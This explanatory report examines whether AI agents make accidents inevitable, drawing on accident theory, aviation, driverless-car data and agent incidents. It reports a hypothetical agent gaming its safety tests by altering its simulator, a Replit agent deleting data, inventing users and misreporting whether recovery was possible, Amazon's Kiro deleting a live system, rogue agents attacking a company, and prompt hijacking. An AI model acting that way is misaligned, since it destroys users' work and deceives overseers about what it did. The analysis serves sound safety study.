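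Leveson and colleagues add that the aircraft carriers had unusual advantages. The researchers watched them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. The technology had changed slowly, and the crews understood it well. Most companies have to make money from products they understand less well, and they cannot stop work whenever conditions are poor.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed likely to favour the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an air base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal to take off instead,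 and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to leave before an officer stopped them.

Safeguards also created new dangers. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland near an early-warning radar station. The bomber had been monitoring the station so that commanders could tell an attack on it from a breakdown. If the bomber had hit the station and one of the bombs had exploded, the accident might have looked to commanders just like an attack.

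According to Perrow, Sagan found that the optimists' theory explained these events less well, partly because organisations within the nuclear forces protected their own interests and often failed to learn from mistakes. Leveson and her co-authors reply that the same near misses could be evidence of either luck or effective defences. Sagan's evidence is a good reason not to treat a clean record as proof of a good organisation, but it doesn't show how long any luck could have lasted.

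### Safety as a control problem

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues think both schools were wrong to classify whole industries. Engineers can design nuclear plants with very different amounts of complexity and coupling, even though nuclear reactions may be hard to slow down. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems tightly coupled because he knew they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

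They argue that if Perrow's chart were right, aircraft would have more accidents than factories, but commercial aircraft have very few, while oil refineries and chemical plants have many. The chemical plant example is unfair to Perrow, because he listed chemical plants separately from manufacturing, in the most dangerous part of the chart. He also put aircraft in that part, so their low number of accidents is a more serious problem for him.

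The optimists made a similar mistake about air traffic control. Leveson and her co-authors write that it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and kept planes far enough apart for controllers to correct an error before it causes an accident. Its safety seems to come more from engineers choosing a safer design than from an organisation managing a dangerous one well.

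Both schools also tend to confuse reliability, which means that a component does what its specification requires, with safety, which means avoiding unacceptable losses. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost even though every component worked properly. Its legs produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded during descent. The software treated the signal as evidence of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

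Leveson and her colleagues therefore treat safety as a control problem. Designers start with the losses they want to prevent and work out constraints that the whole system must obey, such as keeping the power off whenever an access door is open. They then ask who or what enforces each constraint and what information that controller needs. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the situation, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong and nothing corrects it. Controls can also weaken over the years as people adapt to pressure, so someone has to check that they still work.

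The billing agent's dispute over the warehouse line fits this account. The agent read both charges correctly, the bank processed the dispute, and the internet provider followed its rules when it cut off the line. Making any of these parts more reliable would not have helped. The agent's model did not include the firm's second line, and nobody had imposed a constraint such as "do not dispute a charge until the provider has confirmed what it was for".

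This approach gives people more that they can do to prevent accidents than Perrow's does, but it does not guarantee success, because somebody has to think of the right constraints and an organisation has to maintain them. Leveson and colleagues report applying their method to the space shuttle programme, missile defence and outpatient surgery, which shows that it is practical. To show that it prevents accidents, they would also need to compare accident rates with and without it.

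### Known faults in military software

Perrow's theory is about combinations of failures that nobody foresaw, but in *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024), Ding argues that military software accidents often stem from how the software is developed. Developers commonly use a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements at the start and hear from users only near the end. By then, even a known fault may cost too much to repair.

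Three of his four cases are accidents:

- In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis computer system had correct data showing that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings themselves. An engineer at the contractor had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s.
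- In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A third plane destroyed a battery that had locked on to it. Problems with telling friend from foe had already appeared in training exercises.
- In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls made it hard to tell which station was steering. Crews had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and the designers had not consulted the Navy's own experts on how people use machines.

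The fourth example is a success. When the United States evacuated more than 120,000 people from Kabul in 2021, the number of flights strained the Air Force's planning software. Its developers worked closely with its users and made several repairs within 12 hours.

Ding accepts that Perrow's theory explains some of what happened. In one of the Patriot shootings, radars operating near each other created false missile tracks, which would have been hard to predict. He also accepts that training and fatigue mattered, especially on the *McCain*. His evidence that developers or users knew about several of the faults is strong. But he does not compare these systems with others built the same way that had no accidents, and the Kabul operation lasted only 17 days. The cases therefore do not show how much a better development process would reduce accidents overall.

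These cases separate two claims that the argument about AI tends to join: that human error causes harm, and that the harm is unavoidable. Human errors did enter these machines and kill people, as the argument's second premise would suggest, but people could have corrected many of those errors and in some cases had already proposed how. A company that decides to ignore a known fault in an AI agent may make an accident very likely, but it could change that decision.

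### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly acted on a faulty sensor reading while the pilots struggled to understand what was happening. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, so its nose tended to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS to make the plane handle like the older ones. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

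On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air plane in Indonesia read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moved the tail. They landed safely but did not report everything that had happened. The next day another crew flew the same plane, had the same problem and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots switched off the motor, but by then the plane was going so fast that they apparently could not move the tail by hand. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

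People had made errors at every stage:

- **Design.** Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor and act repeatedly. During development it also increased how far each activation could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Its tests of how pilots would respond left out the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off.
- **Certification.** The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed.
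- **Training.** The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS, and pilots of earlier 737s could move to the MAX without time in a simulator. A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on planes whose owners had bought an optional display.

After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency issued instructions to pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

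The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also fixed the warning that tells pilots when the sensors disagree and separated some wiring, and the FAA required simulator training.

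The crashes were not system accidents in Perrow's sense, since a sensor failure is easy to foresee. Comparing two sensors, a simple form of redundancy, was a good remedy because the danger came from one sensor's wrong reading. Leveson's account explains more of what happened. MCAS did what its designers had specified, but it acted on a false model of the plane, and nothing enforced the constraint that it must never overpower the pilots. The crashes are also evidence against relying on an organisation's experience, because Boeing had been building airliners for decades.

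The long-run record is much better than the MAX alone suggests. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977, but only one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while planes became more automated. In 2024, according to IATA, the airline industry's association, seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights killed 244 people aboard. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow conceded that flying had become very safe, but he wrongly expected growing traffic to produce catastrophic accidents every month.

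Aviation shows that fallible organisations can make a dangerous, automated technology far safer over several decades, but not that they can eliminate accidents. With a few fatal crashes a year, another is practically certain. The industry also had advantages that developers of AI agents mostly lack: independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, new designs arrive years apart, and a regulator can ground every plane of a given type.

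### Normal accidents and AI agents

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart. They judged the systems of the time highly complex, because nobody could tell from examining a large neural network how it would respond to new inputs, but still loosely coupled, because few products connected one model to another. They expected coupling to tighten and concluded that, without a change of course, a normal accident would eventually happen. They also proposed adding two properties to Perrow's scheme: availability, because AI is so widely available that a failure can start almost anywhere, and incompleteness, because AI works only up to a certain accuracy.

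Agents have brought much of the coupling that Bianchi and his co-authors expected. A clerk who reads an email, looks up an account and makes a payment connects three systems slowly and can stop between steps. An agent does the same work in seconds, and another company's agent may act on the result. Their prediction of an accident is less well supported. They say that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had described, but Perrow blamed it on avoidable mistakes. They also give all current AI one position, which repeats the error that Leveson and her colleagues found in Perrow's chart. A model that drafts letters for a person to send and an agent that moves money may run on the same network, yet only the agent is tightly coupled to the bank.

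The high-reliability school is less useful to AI companies than its success on aircraft carriers might suggest. The organisations it studied understood their equipment almost completely and changed it slowly. Nobody understands a large language model that well, and developers may replace one within months. AI companies could more easily copy the rule that even the most junior person may stop operations, but Leveson and colleagues explain that it worked so well at sea because a plane that aborts a landing on a carrier usually has empty sky around it. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to planes taking off on another runway. Similarly, an employee can safely halt an agent that is sorting invoices, but halting one halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in neither the old system nor the new one.

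Two commentaries from August 2026 draw different lessons from the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that society should expect such incidents and even welcome them, because people learn from failure. It cites as a model the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that escaped his control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those on the internet. The worm led to the creation of the first national team for responding to computer emergencies.

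This is a reasonable view of accidents that do little damage and whose causes people can establish, which are the conditions the Foundation has in mind. But the history it recounts is discouraging. The emergency team began with four part-time workers, and similar teams around the world took until about 2005 to build a working network. The Foundation says that would be too slow for AI. The people who learn from an accident may also not be the people it harms. Perrow thought that operators took too many risks when the public bore the consequences, and he wanted policies that would make operators pay for their own accidents.

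Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, is more worried about agents that are given the job of repairing failures. Some engineers want agents to respond first when a company's software breaks, and to call a person only if they cannot fix it. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he thinks agents will eventually meet a fault they do not understand, try to repair it and make it worse. Engineers called in late will then have to make sense of the original fault and everything the agents have done, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

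Hochstein gives no estimate of how often this will happen, but his scenario closely resembles Three Mile Island, where the operators' attempts to help made the damage worse. People could take the Morris worm apart and learn how it worked, but Hochstein argues that more capable agents will become harder to predict, because they pursue goals in ways that no human colleague would. If he is right, people may learn less from one incident about the next.

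### Which of Perrow's properties can a deployer change?

Perrow's two properties affect different parts of the condition for harm, *d* + *r* > *h*. Complexity increases the time it takes to detect an error (*d*) and to repair it (*r*). Tight coupling shortens *h*, the time before the damage is permanent, because an error reaches something valuable sooner.

A company that deploys an agent has almost no control over the complexity inside the model, but it can limit the complexity around the model, for example by connecting fewer tools and preventing two agents from editing the same records. It has far more control over coupling. Suppose an agent pays a firm's suppliers and a mistake takes a day to notice. If payments leave at once, the money may be gone by then. Holding each payment to a new supplier for three days wouldn't make the mistake less likely, but it would leave the firm two days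 to cancel. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen for the same purpose, which helps only if the person reads it. In Hochstein's scenario, a company could let agents diagnose faults freely but allow each one only one repair attempt, and only if a person can undo the repair.

Such measures can reduce complexity too. Leveson and her colleagues point out that coupling is one cause of complex interaction, since parts that cannot affect each other cannot combine in surprising ways. But loose coupling usually has drawbacks. Perrow noted that Canada's nuclear reactors were reportedly safer than American ones but much less efficient. A three-day hold would annoy suppliers, and an agent defending a network against attack would be useless if it had to wait three days.

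Some coupling also lies outside any one company's control. As the year 2000 approached, many people feared that computers unable to handle the date would bring each other down. The failures that occurred stayed isolated, which Perrow took as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. Programmers had also spent years fixing the fault before a deadline that everyone knew. A firm that deploys an agent today can delay its own payments, but it cannot slow its customers' agents, and it may not know which of its suppliers depend on the same model.

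## Does more autonomy mean more harm?

A firm worried about its agent's payments can change the agent's surroundings by holding each payment for three days, or reduce its autonomy by making it ask before paying anyone. If harm comes mainly from machines acting before anyone checks, as the argument's third premise implies, firms should concentrate on limiting autonomy. On the rival thesis, the surroundings matter more. Driverless cars offer the best test so far, because people have counted their crashes for years and can compare them with those of human drivers.

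### The case for keeping control

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people hand to an AI agent, the more risk they face. They start from a five-level scale of how much the AI model controls what a program does. The last column applies the scale to the billing job.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Billing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The whole program | It summarises the provider's email |
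| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | How each path works | It labels the email "billing" or "other", and ordinary software does the rest |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter | What the tools do | It picks the refund form and fills it in |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist | It keeps going until the money arrives |
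| Fully autonomous agent | The tools too, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing directly | It writes its own program to deal with the provider's website |

To see how risk changes along this scale, Mitchell and her co-authors collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted these into 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, and reasoned about what would happen to each value as the model controlled more of the program. They describe three patterns:

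- Some risks exist at every level because they come from the underlying model. A language model that makes up facts can do so even in a short summary.
- Autonomy amplifies some risks. The manager can check a made-up account number in a summary, but a multi-step agent may base its next ten steps on it.
- Sometimes autonomy brings both more risk and more benefit. An agent that handles a whole refund saves more time than one that drafts a letter, but people may need longer to find and repair its mistakes.

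Five of the 14 values, including efficiency, belong to the mixed group. For the other nine, including privacy, security and safety, Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with autonomy. On safety, they reason that guardrails cover only what people anticipated, and a more autonomous agent can do more things that nobody anticipated. Steps that are harmless individually may also be harmful in combination. They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and that systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

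Mitchell and her co-authors analyzed values and literature. They did not count accidents at any level of autonomy or compare an agent with a person doing the same job. They judge that risk rises with autonomy, but they do not say by how much. They also do not subtract the harm that autonomy prevents. They mention that robots could defuse bombs and do dangerous factory work, yet they still class safety as a value for which autonomy increases the risk. Whether autonomy makes people less safe overall depends on how many would have been hurt without the robots.

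The scale also combines autonomy with other properties that developers can separate from it. In an appendix, Mitchell and colleagues describe a router's mistakes as reversible and easy to trace, and a fully autonomous agent's mistakes as impossible to verify or correct. But whether a mistake is reversible depends on what the system is connected to. A router that sends an ambulance to the wrong town can cause a death, while an agent that writes and runs code on a spare copy of a company's data may do no lasting damage.

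The case made by Mitchell and her co-authors is strongest at the highest level of autonomy. At the first four levels, developers know which tools the agent has, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. Once an agent writes its own tools, developers no longer have a complete list of what it can do. But it still matters where the code runs. The table counts any agent that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, which would include many coding agents already in use. Elsewhere, Mitchell and her co-authors define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent on a sealed test computer. Their recommendation is much easier to accept under the second definition.

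### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues agree that autonomy brings risks, but they deny that it has to grow as agents become more capable. They describe five levels for developers to choose from, based on the role that remains for the user. In the billing example, the office manager could be:

- **an operator**, who does the job herself and asks the agent for help with parts of it, such as finding an invoice;
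- **a collaborator**, who shares the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time;
- **a consultant**, who gives advice and asks for changes while the agent plans and does the work;
- **an approver**, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something important, such as disputing a payment with the bank;
- **an observer**, who can read the agent's log and press an emergency stop, but has no other control.

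The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent that prepares a research report. A user acting as an operator plans the research and asks the agent for summaries, while a user acting as an observer receives a finished report.

They think the risks of the observer level will usually outweigh the benefits, with two exceptions. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. The other is a task that people demonstrably make worse by intervening. Mitchell and colleagues say they found no clear benefit of full autonomy, so evidence of such a task would count against that finding.

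Feng and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that more autonomy means more danger. They compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that can do so once its user clicks "approve". The second has less autonomy, but they consider the risks similar because only a click separates them. How much an approval reduces the risk depends on how carefully the user checks.

One proposed test of autonomy does not fully separate it from capability. Testers would first run an agent without human help, then gradually add human involvement until it succeeded. An agent that cannot do the job alone would fail the first round, but so would a very capable agent whose developers had told it to wait for approval. Both would get a lower rating, and the test would not show whether each lacked ability or permission.

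The choice is also narrower for some tasks. Nobody can approve each touch of the brakes in a car travelling at 40 miles an hour, so a person can either drive, watch the machine drive and be ready to take over, or let it drive alone.

### Normal technology and its critics

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that danger arises mainly when organisations use AI. They expect accidents to stay manageable partly because organisations are slow to trust new technology with important work. In an earlier study of about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, for purposes such as insurance and criminal justice, they found that most used decades-old statistical methods.

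They also expect systems to earn trust in stages. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory. On this view, people will discover that a machine takes instructions too literally while its tasks are still minor.

One of their own examples shows how this process can go wrong. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It partly relied on doctors having already spotted the problem, because one of its inputs was whether they had prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organisations are cautious about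 complex models, but hospitals were already using the tool when outsiders discovered how badly it worked.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published one of the best-known replies, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in 2025. They argue that AI is spreading faster than the essay suggests, because people such as doctors and lawyers use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to decide. The objection applies even more clearly to agents, because an office manager can connect one to her mailbox in an afternoon, whereas a factory that switched to electricity had to rearrange its machines.

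Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that monitoring and restricted access would contain a system far more capable than the people in charge of it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. The accident record cannot settle this disagreement, which is about systems that do not exist yet.

Two 2026 works discussed earlier raise further problems, although neither was written as a reply to the essay. Marklund and colleagues imagine an energy-grid agent that alters the simulator to pass its safety tests. If a capable agent can do that, success at small tasks is weaker evidence that people can trust it with large ones. Hochstein expects agents to handle most software failures well and then make an unfamiliar one worse. If so, a company could follow the essay's advice by starting with minor repairs, see months of good results,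 and still be unprepared for the unfamiliar failure.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In a joint 2025 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project wrote that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human aims, and that AI should not control critical systems. Both sides therefore think it matters a great deal where people deploy AI. They disagree mainly about whether careful deployment will still be enough as AI becomes more capable.

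### Waymo and human drivers

A driverless taxi fits this report's definition of an agent fairly well, since it receives a destination and chooses its own manoeuvres. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-documented service. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

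| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row means that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. These figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

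The human figures come from police reports and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% rather than 82%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries have no such adjustment, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

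Waymo has an interest in the result, but its researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and US law requires the company to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of the work. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers removed duplicate records and trivial incidents, then kept only the crashes an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police.

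They found 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. There were 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although Waymo had driven relatively little there. The study is not entirely independent of Waymo, because IIHS had to use the company's mileage figures, and Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

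The comparison is with average human drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it does not show how Waymo would compare with a sober and attentive driver. Older cars also make the human average worse, but they do not explain most of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that the driverless cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. Waymo also does not adjust its comparison for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow.

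Total injuries could also rise despite a lower crash rate if cheap taxis led people to travel much further. But with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, people would have to travel more than five times as far to cancel the benefit. Waymo puts the necessary increase at only about 80%, which understates the benefit of its own cars.

These results are evidence against the general claim that risk rises as people give up control, because fewer people are getting hurt on these streets when a machine does the driving. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly answer that a Waymo car is not fully autonomous in their sense, because it does not write its own code and the company decides where it may go. Their recommendation could then still be right. But the cars show that fallible people can build a machine that acts for itself and does less harm than people do at the same job, at least where the job has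 clear limits.

### When the human makes the mistake

Waymo's cars still make mistakes, and human involvement does not always prevent them. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

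The car might have stayed where it was if it had had more autonomy. Mitchell and her co-authors support their case for human control with a false nuclear alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems, so they had information that the faulty computer lacked. The assistant in Michigan, by contrast, was further from the bus than the car was. Human control is most useful when the person knows something that the machine does not and has time to use it.

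The software also had problems. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 of the company's vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing its fix.

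Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so these incidents do not appear in its injury figures. They still matter because a child may run out from behind a stopped bus. They also show that a company with a very good safety record can find a fault and wrongly believe it has fixed it. This is a reason to doubt that the chance of harm always falls as companies learn.

### The Uber and Cruise accidents

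On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings the following year.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, switching back and forth. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she would go. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing the road away from marked crossings. The software detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent the car from braking for false alarms. Uber had also arranged for the manufacturer's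 emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

The employee had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them alert. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

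On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as its designers had intended for a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

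Pulling over is usually sensible, since a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. Here it did harm because the software did not register that a person was under the car. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that machines default to a safe state when something goes wrong, but the accident shows that designers cannot always choose that state in advance.

Cruise then failed to tell regulators clearly that its car had dragged the woman. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi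 business that December.

Uber's test car was the only one of the three with a person ready to take over, so it should have been the safest if autonomy alone determined harm. It killed someone after about two million miles of testing by the company, although a single death is weak evidence of a rate. Cruise and Waymo ran cars with similar autonomy, and the official findings about Cruise mostly concern its software and its honesty. This supports the rival thesis, but the comparison is rough because the companies used different technology in different years. The federal data also can't be used to compare Cruise's cars with human drivers. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that a person would probably have reported, but could not calculate a rate because only Waymo supplied its mileage.

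Narayanan and Kapoor use the same companies to argue that safety helps a company succeed in the market. Waymo has the best safety record and leads the market, while Cruise has closed and Uber has sold its self-driving unit. They believe that better safety helped cause Waymo's success, partly because Cruise lost its permit. But the state could only take that step because Cruise needed a permit and investigators could trace an injury to a particular car. As they acknowledge, neither the market nor regulators acted as effectively on social media, where it is much harder to show that a company's software caused a particular harm. The harm some agents cause will be similarly hard to trace. A firm will soon learn that its agent has caused the provider to cut off a line, but it may never learn that an agent sorting job applications has rejected its best candidates.

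### How far must a car drive before anyone can compare deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it says its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful result. Fatal crashes are very rare per mile. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far self-driving cars would need to travel for such a comparison.

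If human drivers would be expected to cause *m* deaths over some distance, and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none at all is e^(−*m*). This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3. A driverless fleet would therefore need to cover

3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death before anyone could say, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of that.

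A fleet that does cause some deaths must drive much further before we can tell that it is safer than human drivers. Suppose its cars are half as deadly. Over 1.1 billion miles, we would expect human drivers to cause 12 deaths and the cars to cause six. If the cars were really as deadly as human drivers, they would cause six or fewer deaths a little less than 5% of the time. So detecting even this large an improvement would take about four times Waymo's total mileage, and with bad luck it could easily take longer.

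Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so we can gather enough data on them sooner. They are a reasonable guide to deaths if the two have similar causes, and Waymo points out that its cars do not speed, drive drunk or get distracted, which are among the main causes of road deaths. But a machine could fail in ways that people do not. The total combines many versions of the software, so it cannot rule out a new fault in the latest one, and a bad update could affect every car at once.

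### Agents with open-ended tasks

Waymo's results may not apply to agents that do office work, write software or manage a company's computers. A car can only steer, speed up, slow down and signal, and in most emergencies it can stop. Waymo also chose which cities to operate in, and it had worked on the technology for 11 years before offering driverless rides to the public in 2020. A general-purpose agent may have access to hundreds of programs, and customers may use it for tasks its developers never tested.

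People also have more opportunities to mislead an agent. Drivers and pedestrians rarely try to take control of a Waymo car, whereas an agent that reads email receives text from strangers all day. Mitchell and colleagues warn about "hijacking", in which an outsider plants instructions that make an agent send out confidential information. Accident rates from ordinary use are weak evidence about this danger, because attackers look for the cases in which the agent fails.

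The harm agents do is also harder to measure than the harm from driverless cars. One mile in Phoenix is reasonably comparable with another, but a task can be anything from correcting a spelling mistake to moving a hospital's records. Car crashes usually leave damage, and the law requires companies to report them, though IIHS still considers the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Firms that use office agents generally don't publish how many tasks they assign or how many go wrong.

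Rare events are a problem here too. Suppose a clerk handling billing disputes makes a seriously harmful mistake once in 10,000 cases. An agent would have to handle about 30,000 disputes without such a mistake before its owner could be 95% confident that it was no worse. A firm with 50 disputes a month would need 50 years to reach that number. Several thousand firms could reach it together within a week, but only by combining results from agents with different permissions and instructions. The developer may also replace the underlying model a few months later, and the old results might not apply to the new one.

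Firms could make some jobs more like driving in Phoenix by giving an agent a fixed list of actions, recording every task and having people handle a random share of the same work for comparison. This would suit billing disputes well. It would be much less useful for an agent that repairs unfamiliar faults, because nobody can list the necessary actions beforehand, and two faults may have too little in common for a fair comparison.

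## Were the incidents of 2025 and 2026 failures of people or of machines?

The main evidence about office and coding agents is a few incidents that became public because a customer complained, an employee talked to a journalist or a company published its own findings. In most, some people blamed the agent and others blamed whoever set it up.

### Replit, Amazon and Meta

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He typed his most important restrictions in capital letters. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that the agent worked well enough for eight days. On the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of business executives. It also created 4,000 records of nonexistent users. When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly said he could not. Replit's chief executive,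 Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, in effect treating the incident as a design flaw.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports both the Financial Times's account of the incident and Amazon's. Amazon said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. It blamed "user error", because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and called the incident "a user access control issue,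 not an AI autonomy issue". It added that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

The Financial Times also reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Neither this engineer nor the one in a second, smaller incident needed a colleague's approval, which Amazon normally required. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon afterwards made review by a colleague compulsory for anyone changing live systems.

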